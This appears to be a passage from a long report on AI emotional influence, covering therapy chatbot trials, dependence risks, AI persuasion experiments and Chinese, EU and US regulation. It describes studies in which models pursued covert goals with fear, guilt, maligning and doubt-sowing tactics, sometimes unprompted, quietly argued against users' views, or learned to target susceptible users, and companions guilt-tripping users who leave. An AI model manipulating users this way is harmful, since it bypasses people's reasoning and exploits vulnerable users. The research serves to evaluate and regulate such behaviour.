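Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, find smaller benefits than the Therabot trial did. Yesil (2026), in *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value*, summarises one from November 2026 that covers 20 trials of generative chatbots. Two others from autumn 2026 are narrower: *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion* covers university students, and *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* covers chatbots that use CBT. The table gives their estimates in standard deviations, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Negative numbers mean fewer symptoms than in the comparison groups:

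| Trials | Depression | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| Generative chatbots | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.02) | −0.14 (−0.31 to 0.02) |
| Chatbots for students, against little or no treatment | −0.41 (−0.56 to −0.27) | −0.44 (−0.60 to −0.27) |
| CBT chatbots | −0.40 (−0.62 to −0.17) | −0.03 (−0.15 to 0.09) |

An effect of 0.21 means that a randomly chosen chatbot user would be less depressed than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no effect. This result is uncertain because a more cautious statistical method gave an interval that included zero. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias, and few followed people for more than three months.

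All three meta-analyses suggest some benefit for depression, but their results for anxiety conflict. Therabot's effect on anxiety was several times the average for generative chatbots. Therabot may be unusually good, or its first trial may have overestimated the effect. Another trial by an independent team would help show which is true.

Simply offering people a chatbot may do little to reduce distress. *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (Yesil, 2026) describes a study in which a chatbot offered to pregnant women and new mothers did not reduce their anxiety or depression over a year.

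### The problem with waiting lists

Comparisons with a waiting list tend to exaggerate the benefits of treatment. People who get the chatbot receive daily attention and expect to improve, while those waiting know they have been given nothing and may put off seeking other help. These comparisons also can't separate the effect of therapeutic techniques from the effect of having something to talk to.

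Comparing a therapy chatbot with another conversational program can show whether the therapy content adds any benefit, but few trials have done this. A meta-analysis of student trials found two, which together showed no reliable benefit of the therapy chatbot. The estimate for depression slightly favoured the other program (0.17), but the interval, from −0.58 to 0.91, was so wide that the therapy chatbot could have been much better or much worse.

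The usual reply is that many patients face a waiting list or no treatment at all. The US has one available provider for every 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety, according to Jacobson, and nearly three-quarters of the people given Therabot were receiving no other treatment. For them, it matters most whether the chatbot is better than nothing. A health service deciding what to buy also needs to know whether the chatbot is better than a simpler scripted program, which might work as well and cost less.

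### Why empathy ratings are not enough

People rated AI replies as more empathetic than health professionals' replies in 13 of 15 studies covered by an October 2025 review. This matters because patients may tell more to someone who seems to understand them. But empathy ratings measure how a reply comes across, and a patient who feels understood can still be just as depressed a month later.

In the British trial, relationship-seeking chatbots made people feel much more understood but had no detectable effect on their emotional health.

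Therapy also requires skills beyond replying kindly. Dolan (2026) reports in *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* that researchers scored a chatbot's sessions on a scale normally used for human therapists. The chatbot showed remarkable empathy but had difficulty adapting CBT techniques to the individual user. A chatbot might respond warmly to the student who fears her exam but then give her a breathing exercise when her real problem is that she has not started revising.

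### The bond and the risk of dependence

The therapeutic alliance is the trust and cooperation between a therapist and a patient, and therapists consider it essential to treatment. Therabot's users reported an alliance about as strong as the one patients report with human therapists. Users often started conversations themselves, sometimes in the middle of the night. Jacobson told Dartmouth that his team was surprised that users treated Therabot almost like a friend.

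A patient's bond with a chatbot can keep her in treatment, but it can also make her dependent on the chatbot. In the Kai trial, the loneliest students used the chatbot for 124 minutes a week, compared with 61 for the least lonely, and Kai reduced anxiety more in lonelier students. Students who sent more messages also improved more, but the messages may not have caused the improvement, because people who find a chatbot helpful have a reason to keep using it. Shoshani and colleagues warn that some users may come to rely on a chatbot and avoid other people. The lonelier users who benefit most may also be the most likely to become dependent.

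Ifländer and colleagues describe one way this could happen. Someone used to a chatbot that is always patient may find it harder to tolerate the misunderstandings in human relationships and the work of making up afterwards. Kai's designers tried to counter this with exercises that draw users' attention to the people in their lives. The trial can't show whether the exercises worked, because it did not measure loneliness or time spent with others. Use declined, with 61% of students still active in the twelfth week, which suggests that most were not dependent on Kai.

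### Crises and supervision

Chat logs from 19 people harmed by general chatbots show that these chatbots have sometimes failed people in crisis, even encouraging self-harm. Heinz and colleagues contrast companion chatbots with systems built for treatment, writing that companion chatbots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms" (quoted in *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial*, Psychiatric News, 2025).

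The distinction is reasonable, but the trials provide little evidence that therapy chatbots are safe in a crisis without human help. Kai's trial excluded people who were acutely suicidal, and Therabot's had staff ready to step in. Therabot's developers warn that generative AI can become dangerous to people in crisis unless clinicians oversee it, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026).

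Supervising therapy chatbots takes trained people, which weakens the argument that the chatbots are needed because therapists are scarce. At the rate in the Therabot trial, staff at a service with a million users would have to intervene about 264,000 times in eight weeks, in addition to checking every reply. Kai's clinicians review only flagged conversations, which takes far less time, but they may never see a crisis that the software misses. Even so, one clinician could probably supervise many more patients this way than treat in person.

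### Influence on the patient's behalf

A therapy chatbot and a manipulative companion may use much the same skills. Both can learn what a user fears and choose words that change how she feels. But the user of a therapy chatbot has asked for this and chosen the goal. If her goal is to be less anxious, she has not agreed to let the chatbot make her feel guilty about logging off.

It also matters who benefits from the outcome that developers measure. A patient is better off if her symptoms improve, whether or not the provider earns anything, but her minutes of use can rise while she gets worse. A therapy chatbot still has to hold people's attention to some extent, because up to 96% of users abandon digital treatments that have no human guidance, according to *Generative AI Chatbots Could Take Over Our Emotional Lives*. Kai sends reminders and inspirational quotations for this reason. These help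 the patient only as long as more use improves her health, so the provider has to keep checking that it does.

Treatment is also meant to end, so a good therapist tries to make herself unnecessary. A therapy chatbot should at least let users leave without pressuring them to stay, as the wellness app Flourish did in the audit of farewells. Patients and regulators can check for these features, but they do not guarantee that every message is fair, since even a well-meant message can bypass a patient's reasoning.

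The trials had an end date, but a commercial service may not. After 12 weeks with Kai, 76% of users wanted to continue, compared with 58% of people in group therapy. Some of them may have needed more treatment. But a company that charges by the month earns most from users who feel helped but never feel well enough to leave. Human therapists who charge by the session have a similar incentive, but they can lose their licence for exploiting a patient.

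## Emotional appeals in AI persuasion

Unlike a therapy chatbot, a chatbot that argues for a policy or asks for a donation influences feelings only as a means to another goal, if it does so at all. Politicians and charities have long used fear, guilt and pity in this way. In experiments so far, chatbots have changed opinions mainly by giving people a lot of information, but many people worry that AI will make emotional appeals more effectively than humans do.

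### How Google DeepMind tested manipulation

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the company's Gemini 3 Pro model could manipulate people. They define manipulation as influencing people by bypassing their ability to reason. They ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India), with 10,101 people in total.

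Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. Depending on the subject, they said whether they supported a policy such as live facial recognition by police, how they would split a sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or which of two food supplements they preferred. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one of three conditions:

- **Tactics:** Gemini had a covert goal, such as winning people over to the risky fund, and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
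- **Goal only:** Gemini had a covert goal but no instructions to manipulate, and the researchers told it not to deceive people or make things up.
- **Cards:** Participants turned over cards with arguments favouring one side and did not talk to a chatbot.

After at least five rounds of chat, or after reading the cards, participants gave their opinion again. The researchers counted a belief as flipped if it crossed the midpoint to the side the chatbot or cards supported. They counted it as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on that side moved at least half the remaining distance towards full agreement, for example from 60 to 80.

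They also measured behaviour by offering participants a free action, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and one that cost them some of their bonus, such as donating to a campaign group, investing in their chosen funds or ordering a trial of the supplement. The researchers explained afterwards that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

### Eight tactics

The researchers looked for eight manipulative tactics. By definition, appeals to fear and guilt work by causing a feeling. The last column is an interpretation of how far each of the others does too:

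| Tactic | What the chatbot does | Works through emotion? |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal to fear | Exaggerates a danger or invents one | Yes |
| Appeal to guilt | Makes people feel that they have done wrong, or would by not acting | Yes |
| Othering and maligning | Blames or disparages another group | Partly (hostility) |
| Social conformity pressure | Presses people to follow a group's norms | Partly (shame) |
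| False urgency or scarcity | Pretends that time or supplies are short | Partly (anxiety) |
| False promises | Offers a reward that is unlikely to arrive | Partly (hope) |
| Doubt in one's environment | Undermines trust in other people, the news or institutions | Mostly not |
| Doubt in one's perception | Makes people question their own memory or judgement | Mostly not |

A second language model searched Gemini's replies for these tactics, but only in the public policy experiments. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies in the tactics condition and 8.8% in the goal-only condition. Appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and maligning were the most common in both conditions, so Gemini sometimes used emotional appeals without being told to.

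These percentages depend on what the second model counted as an emotional appeal. Someone arguing for facial recognition can hardly avoid mentioning crime, and doing so is an appeal to fear only if they exaggerate the danger. The model classified about 95% of clear examples correctly, but it agreed with human raters on only 57% of a set with many borderline cases.

### More tactics, similar results

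The researchers reported how well Gemini did as odds ratios. In finance, among people who began by favouring the other fund, 327 flipped and 175 did not in the tactics condition, which gives odds of 1.87. With the cards, 153 flipped and 282 did not, for odds of 0.54. Dividing 1.87 by 0.54 gives an odds ratio of about 3.4. A ratio of 1 would mean that Gemini did no better than the cards. In each cell below, the first number is for the tactics condition and the second for the goal-only condition:

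| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief strengthened | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Belief flipped | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
| Free action | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Action that cost money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

Gemini's advantage over the cards was much larger in finance than in health, largely because the cards were less persuasive in finance. In the tactics condition, Gemini strengthened the beliefs of 59% of eligible people in health and 49% in finance, while the cards did so for 58% in health and 17% in finance. The health cards quoted reviews from supposed users of the supplements, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

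Comparing the two versions of Gemini tests whether the tactics themselves helped. In public policy, replies in the tactics condition contained manipulative tactics more than three times as often, yet the two versions did not differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. In finance and health, where the researchers did not count tactics, the tactics condition did significantly better on three of the eight outcomes: strengthening beliefs in both subjects and flipping them in health.

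Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model uses manipulative tactics does not reliably predict how often it succeeds. A safety test that only counted tactics could therefore pass a highly persuasive model or fail an ineffective one.

They also checked which tactics went with success. In conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, people were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in the direction it wanted. They were more likely to change their beliefs in conversations where it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. (These are corrected results, because the team found an error in how it had originally filtered the data.)

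Fear and guilt may have put people off, or Gemini may have turned to them when people were already resisting. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the researchers did not randomly assign individual tactics. The study also counted Gemini's emotional appeals without measuring what people felt, and an appeal to guilt may not have made anyone feel guilty. The results don't show that emotion never helps, since maligning a group can make people angry at it.

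In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested a set of psychological tactics together, including charm and guilt trips. They randomly assigned 233 people to make hypothetical decisions with a neutral chatbot, one with a hidden harmful goal, or one with both a hidden harmful goal and a list of the tactics. In emotional dilemmas, such as how to handle a conflict, people switched to a harmful option 12.8% of the time with the neutral chatbot, 42.3% with the hidden goal alone and 41.5% with the goal and the list. The chatbot with only a hidden goal may have used some of the same tactics unprompted, so the result shows only that giving a model the list did not make people switch to harmful options more often.

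When the chatbot had the list, it tried to make people feel good in 46% of its replies to the emotional dilemmas and used guilt trips in 5%.

### Information and opinions

The strongest evidence that information matters more than other techniques comes from *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025). In three experiments, 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with 76,977 British adults. The researchers gave the models one of eight instructions, such as to tell stories, appeal to the person's moral values, listen first and argue later, or provide facts and evidence.

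Telling the model to use facts worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the researchers told it only to be as persuasive as it could. Telling it to listen first or to appeal to moral values worked less well than this basic instruction. None of the eight instructions focused purely on stirring up emotion, although stories and moral appeals often work partly through feelings.

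Models were also more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Across the different instructions, each additional claim was associated with 0.3 points more opinion change. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness among all the versions tested.

The researchers also used a version of the learning loop. They trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would change a person's opinion most, and the chatbot sent that reply. This made openly available models 2.3 points more persuasive. The chosen replies contained more claims, and slightly fewer of the claims were accurate. The researchers did not measure whether the replies were also more emotional.

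The information was often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. But telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive, so the errors seem to be a by-product of making many claims. This kind of persuasion looks like reasoning but can still mislead people.

Language models may use information to persuade partly because that is how they usually write. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026), an audit of everyday conversations, found that models persuade mainly with logic and evidence, while people use more emotion and social pressure. But telling models to be emotional does not seem to help them change opinions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which emotional messages seemed less persuasive than logical ones.

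### Debate champions and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI against 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points further. This suggests that emotion may not be the key to persuasion, since skilled people might be expected to beat a machine if it were.

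The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as a person, its checkable claims fell from 37 per conversation to about 12. It also lost its advantage over the debaters, who had received extra coaching by then.

Slowing the AI down also made people feel less understood, by 6.8 points out of 100, so the change affected more than information. But their ratings of its arguments and of how much they had learned fell by nearly twice as much. Human persuaders who said they relied mainly on stories, shared values or listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

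The researchers then tested persuasion in fundraising, where an emotional appeal might seem more useful. They recruited 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. The canvassers and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 each tried to persuade people to give the charity some of a £1 bonus. People who talked to the canvassers gave about 7p more than people who had a neutral chat, while those who talked to the AI gave about 21p more, an effect more than three times as large.

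Emotional appeals probably don't explain this result. The researchers had told the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves, not to arouse pity or guilt. People rated it higher than the canvassers at stirring their emotions, but also at all six other methods of persuasion in the survey. The largest gaps were in helping them plan how to give, leading them through a series of small commitments and showing them what their money would do. People who have just decided to donate may also rate everything about the conversation more highly.

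The test may have been unfair to the canvassers because they had to type, and good fundraisers may move people emotionally with their voices and faces.

### Getting people to act

Information matters less when the aim is to make people act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models tried to persuade British adults to sign real petitions. The second of two experiments, with 9,950 people, compared eight strategies. In one, the models used vivid images of injustice to arouse empathy and moral outrage. In another, they asked people to imagine regretting that they had done nothing.

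All eight strategies raised the share of people who signed. Letting the model combine the other seven strategies had the largest effect, at 23.7 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how to act came next (21.2), then building up small commitments (20.6). Facts about the issue changed opinions most but had the smallest effect on signing, at 16.2 points. Appeals to emotion and anticipated regret therefore each added between 16.2 and 20.6 points.

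This experiment provides the most direct evidence on the question, because the researchers assigned the emotional strategy at random and afterwards asked people what they had felt. The models could generally evoke the intended emotions on request, and doing so led many people to sign, but other strategies worked about as well.

The effect on signing was mainly among people who already supported the cause, while the effect on opinions was mainly among those who didn't. Emotional appeals may therefore be better for getting sympathisers to act than for converting opponents. However, signing a petition is easy, so the findings might not generalise well to harder decisions.

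### Eight weeks of covert argument

Participants in these experiments were paid to discuss a subject with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion hidden in ordinary use. They built a general assistant similar to ChatGPT and recruited 3,160 American voters, who used it for four weeks to get accustomed to it.

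For the next eight weeks, one group's assistant quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Everyone else had an unmodified assistant, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the covert arguments would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the conversation by about 21 points. The 1-point estimate is too uncertain to rule out no effect (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7).

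One reason for the difference is that the assistant mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations. In the covert group, 40% of people never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create more openings. When the assistant did mention it, it wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. The researchers also measured the open conversation's effect immediately, which favoured it. But even people who'd had an opening for the subject in the day before the survey moved less than a third as far as people in the open conversation.

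Covert persuasion can work if people spend long enough on the subject. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with the assistant, which covertly took a favourable view of it with some of them. Those people's opinions moved by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

Users in the covert group also rated the assistant as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it. A company that tried harder to persuade users would probably succeed with more of them but also lose more customers.

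AI systems may have more opportunities to influence people's emotions than their views on policy. Most people seldom talk about basic income, but a companion app that makes users feel guilty about leaving can do so at the end of every conversation. People also bring up their own feelings with chatbots far more readily than they bring up economic policy.

### What short experiments with strangers cannot test

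These results are evidence against the fear that a chatbot can control what strangers believe by finding the right emotional trigger. They support a different worry, that it can overwhelm people with more claims than they can check. The effects mostly fade, though. In the study with the debaters, AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, and its effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

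But nearly all the participants were talking to a chatbot they had just met. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within existing relationships. "I'd be so disappointed in you" might hurt coming from a companion that someone has grown attached to over weeks, even if it would only seem odd from a stranger. Velez and colleagues gave people four weeks to get used to their assistant, and those who trusted it were not significantly easier to persuade, but it was an ordinary assistant that didn't try to befriend them.

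The experiments also dealt mainly with opinions, money and petitions. Akbulut and colleagues list mental health, companionship and romance among the areas that still need testing. Emotional pressure might work well to stop someone from ending a relationship with the chatbot, or with a person it has disparaged, even if it works poorly to change her view of facial recognition. The goodbye experiments showed that some emotional tactics can delay people, at least briefly.

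Averages can also hide a few people who are easy to frighten or shame. Researchers have good reason to exclude such people from studies, as Sabour and colleagues did when they screened out those at risk of distress. Chatbots in ordinary use have no such screening. In simulations by Williams, Carroll and colleagues, a model learned to identify its most susceptible users and treat them differently.

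*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) calls for studies that follow persuasion over time in real settings. To test emotional influence, researchers could let people get to know an AI companion over several months, then randomly assign it to make a request using reasons, an emotional appeal, or both. An ethics board would allow only a harmless request, such as a small donation, so the experiment could not show how much a companion might persuade a lonely person to give up.

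## Laws on emotional influence

Governments have begun to regulate emotional influence without waiting for experiments on long relationships between people and AI. China regulates emotional bonds between users and chatbots. The European Union (EU) bans manipulation that causes significant harm and restricts emotion recognition systems. In the United States, California and New York mainly require companion chatbots to disclose that they are AI and to respond properly when users mention suicide.

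### China's measures

On 10 April 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China and four other government bodies issued interim measures on human-like interactive AI services. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover services that imitate a person's personality, way of thinking and style of communication to offer the public "sustained emotional interaction", as Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) translates it. Customer service, question answering, work assistants, education and scientific research fall outside the measures if they do not involve such interaction. The measures probably do not apply to providers based abroad, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

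When China published a draft at the end of 2025, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) asked whether it would cover only companion chatbots or virtually all chatbots. The word "sustained" and the list of exclusions partly answer that question, but a homework assistant that a pupil confides in every night is still hard to classify. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, told Science and Technology Daily, in *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026), that long-term memory and a fixed personality can turn a chatbot into a source of sustained emotional interaction.

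The law firm City-Yuwa has published a full Japanese translation of the measures (2026). These are the main rules on emotional influence:

- Providers must not make it a goal of the service to replace users' social lives, control their psychology, or make them addicted or dependent (Article 10).
- If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind her prominently, for example with a pop-up, that she is talking to an AI (Article 18).
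- After every two hours of continuous use, the provider must remind the user to watch the time (Article 18).
- If a user shows extreme emotions, the service must respond with calming words and encourage her to seek help. If she is clearly at risk of suicide or faces a major financial loss, the provider must intervene and contact her guardian or emergency contact (Article 13).
- When a user asks to leave, the service must stop promptly, and the provider must not obstruct her by continuing the interaction (Article 19).

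Under the legal text, the two-hour reminder applies to everyone, although some English summaries, including Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), describe it as applying only to dependent users.

Providers may not offer anyone under 18 a virtual partner or relative. Children under 14 need a parent's or guardian's consent for any other human-like service. Providers must also identify minors and switch them to a special mode that has time limits and lets parents block particular characters, restrict spending and receive safety warnings.

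Another article bars companies from training models on sensitive personal information from users' chats without separate consent, or passing chats to third parties without permission, unless the law provides otherwise. A sale that includes users' chat histories, like Character.AI's, would therefore raise questions under these measures too.

A provider that refuses to correct a violation, or commits a serious one, can be fined 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,500 to $15,000), or up to 200,000 yuan if the violation harms someone's life or health. These fines are small for a large company, and regulators' power to shut down a service is a far greater threat. App stores must also check that a companion app has filed its safety assessment, and can refuse to list it.

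### How Chinese companies responded

Tencent removed custom AI characters from its chatbot Yuanbao on 30 June. ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, China's two largest AI apps, followed on 15 July. Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen about 166 million, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

The measures did not require the platforms to close the feature, since adults in China may still have AI partners. But users had created so many characters that the companies could hardly check them all. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Lin and Peng for *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) that the platforms closed it to be on the safe side. ByteDance moved the business to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and directed Doubao's users there.

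Most of the enforcement reported so far concerns sexual content and children, not emotional dependence. In May, before the measures took effect, officials in Hangzhou told the operator of the companion app EchoMe to withdraw it from app stores and make changes. Reporters from *Southern Metropolis Daily* had found sexualised characters on such apps and youth modes that users could skip with one tap. Regulators in Shanghai have removed 14,000 AI characters, according to Lin and Peng. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (Peng, 2026) reports that in July the national regulator began a four-month campaign to protect minors online, which targets AI characters that produce suggestive content. On the day the measures took effect, one app still offered a 16-year-old girl as a character.

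The age rules are also easy to get round. A month after they took effect, the Beijing News's *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026) described a pupil in her last year of junior high school who had four accounts on one companion app. Her account for minors steered her towards stories about friendship, while her three adult accounts mostly offered romance and had no time limit. China's national identity system should make age checks easier than elsewhere, but Just Security notes that children can register with an adult's details. They have a reason to do so, since Maoxiang's mode for minors offers only four characters, all teachers or tutors.

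### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act bans manipulation by any AI system, not just companions. The ban, in Article 5, has applied since 2 February 2025. To show that a system broke it, a regulator has to establish that:

1. the system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
2. these appreciably impaired people's ability to make an informed decision, and so materially distorted their behaviour;
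3. people made a decision they would not otherwise have made;
4. the result caused significant harm, or was reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. Under this ban, the regulator must still show distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but does not have to identify a manipulative technique.

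Both bans apply to a system with the objective "or the effect" of distorting behaviour, even if the company did not intend to distort it. This matters for systems that learn from rewards. In non-binding guidelines published in February 2025, the European Commission recognises that a system can pick up manipulative techniques from its training data or from human feedback without anyone planning it. A company could not defend a chatbot that makes users feel guilty merely by showing that no employee had written its messages.

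According to the Act's preamble, lawful advertising is not in itself harmful manipulation, and the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment.

Article 5 also bans systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission interprets the exception narrowly, so an employer cannot use it to monitor staff for stress or burnout. It also reads the ban as covering only inferences from biometric data, such as a face, a voice or a pattern of typing, so the ban would not cover software that judges an employee's mood solely from the words in her emails. The Act doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion, which might exempt a tool like MetLife's, which shows a coffee cup to call-centre agents who sound tired.

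Since 2 August 2026, organisations that use emotion recognition where it remains legal have had to inform the people exposed to it, except in some police work. The workplace ban would not stop a bank from analysing callers' voices for anger, as Budapest Bank did, because callers are not its employees, but the bank would now have to tell them. The Act also requires providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI, unless this is obvious.

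A company that breaks one of the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The EU's maximum fines are much larger than China's, but the conduct it bans is much harder to prove.

### American state laws

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. It covers systems that simulate a sustained relationship by remembering users, asking unprompted questions about their emotions and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. Providers must remind users that they are not talking to a human, at least every three hours in a long conversation. They must also detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

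California's law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also suggest a break every three hours and take steps to prevent sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for $1,000 per violation or their actual losses, whichever is greater.

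An early version of the California bill would have required operators to take reasonable steps to stop companions from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals or encouraging more use. Legislators removed this requirement before the bill passed. The final law covers what companions disclose and how they handle dangerous subjects, but it leaves companies free to train them on engagement.

Oregon and Washington have passed laws that come closer to regulating emotional influence, though they will not give adults the same protection as minors. From 1 January 2027, the laws will restrict certain manipulative tactics towards minors, including reward loops and messages that simulate abandonment, according to Just Security.

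No federal law specifically bans AI companions from making adults dependent on them. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they assess the safety of their companions, especially for children. Just Security found that nearly a year later the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action. The FTC can still use its general power against unfair or deceptive business practices, and states can use their own consumer laws, as Kentucky has done against Character.AI.

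### One goodbye under three sets of laws

Suppose an adult who knows that her companion is an AI tells it she is going to bed. It replies that the evenings are lonely without her and asks how she can leave it like this.

| Where | Rule most likely to apply | What a regulator would have to prove |
|---|---|---|
| China | Ban on obstructing a user who wants to leave | She asked to leave, and the companion obstructed her by continuing |
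| EU | Ban on manipulative techniques | The reply impaired her ability to decide, changed what she did, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm |
| California and New York | None in the companion laws, if the company has made the required disclosures | |
| US federal law | Ban on unfair practices | Substantial injury that she could not reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh |

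China's rule fits the case best because the regulator would not have to prove harm, dependence or intent. But the company could argue that "I'm going to bed" is not covered by Article 19, which mentions requests made by closing a window, speaking a command or typing a keyword. It could also argue that a sad reply does not obstruct anyone who can close the app. If regulators accepted these arguments, the article would require little more than a working exit button.

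The other Chinese rules are harder to apply. Article 8 prohibits pleasing users excessively, inducing emotional dependence and damaging users' real relationships. In Sixth Tone's translation, a service breaks the rule if it induces dependence *and* damages relationships, while Just Security's version uses "or". With "and", the regulator would also have to show that the user's friendships or marriage had suffered.

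Article 8 also prohibits emotional manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their own interests. Paying for a subscription the user can't afford might qualify as such a decision, but staying up a few more minutes probably wouldn't.

Whether a service violates Article 10 depends on its goal, so the regulator would need the company's records to establish that goal. A company that trained its AI companion to maximise minutes of use could say that it sought only longer use and never intended dependence. A ban based on goals will miss such a companion, which uses guilt only to prolong use, unless regulators also treat the predictable results of the training reward as part of the goal.

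In Europe, a companion's needy reply to a single goodbye would almost certainly not meet the test of significant harm, since such replies delayed people by less than half a minute on average in the experiment by De Freitas and colleagues. A regulator would have to show that the companion's replies over hundreds of evenings had caused harm, for instance by making the user lose sleep or withdraw from friends. If the user were a child, the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities might fit better, but the regulator would still have to prove that significant harm was at least likely. The EU's older consumer law may be easier to use, since it prohibits undue influence over consumers' decisions without requiring significant harm.

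The FTC would face much the same problem with injury. It could instead argue that the reply is deceptive, because the companion does not spend its evenings alone. But the user knows the companion is software, and the FTC would have to show that the claim was likely to mislead a reasonable person about something that mattered to the user's choice. If she were under 18 and lived in Oregon or Washington, the laws that take effect in 2027 would offer a more direct case, because the reply resembles the simulated abandonment they address.

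### Harm that builds up slowly

Emotional dependence develops over months, and each message may do too little damage to measure. The preamble to the AI Act says that significant harm can accumulate over time, so the main difficulty is proving it. The British trial of relationship-seeking chatbots found no detectable effect on emotional health, and longer surveys have linked AI companions to lower wellbeing without showing that they caused it. A regulator with only this evidence would have trouble proving that a companion had harmed a particular user.

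China has no measurable threshold for deciding when a service induces addiction or when a user's emotions call for human help, Zhang told Lin and Peng. This leaves companies unsure when to act. Providers must submit a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The assessment covers how long people use the service and how the provider handles crises, but Just Security points out that it has no separate category for emotional dependence.

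Rules against specific conduct avoid much of the difficulty. A regulator can test whether a companion chatbot tries to keep users from leaving by sending it a few hundred goodbyes, as De Freitas and colleagues did. A rule against this conduct would also catch some harmless replies, like "You're leaving already?", but users lose little if the chatbot says good night instead. But these rules work only for tactics that somebody has already identified, and a system trained on engagement can learn new ones.

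To study slower effects, regulators could ask large companies to run the experiments that outsiders cannot. A company could randomly give some users a less clingy version of its AI companion for six months, then compare their sleep, friendships and ability to cut down their use with those of other users. The company would need users' consent and someone independent to check the results.

### Watching users in order to protect them

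China's measures require companies to monitor users' feelings, because a provider can't respond to dependence or despair without looking for it. These users may be confiding things they tell nobody else. European law restricts emotion recognition at work, partly because it is intrusive and unreliable, while Chinese law makes a form of it compulsory in AI companions. The measures also require providers to protect users' privacy, which conflicts with monitoring their feelings.

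As with lie detection at the border, most alarms would be false if dependence is rare. Suppose a companion app has a million users and 0.15% of them are dependent, matching OpenAI's estimate of heightened attachment among ChatGPT users. Suppose too that the app's software flags 95% of dependent users and 5% of everyone else. (These error rates are invented, and dependence may well be more common on a companion app.) The software would correctly flag 1,425 people and wrongly flag 49,925, so only one flagged person in 36 would be dependent.

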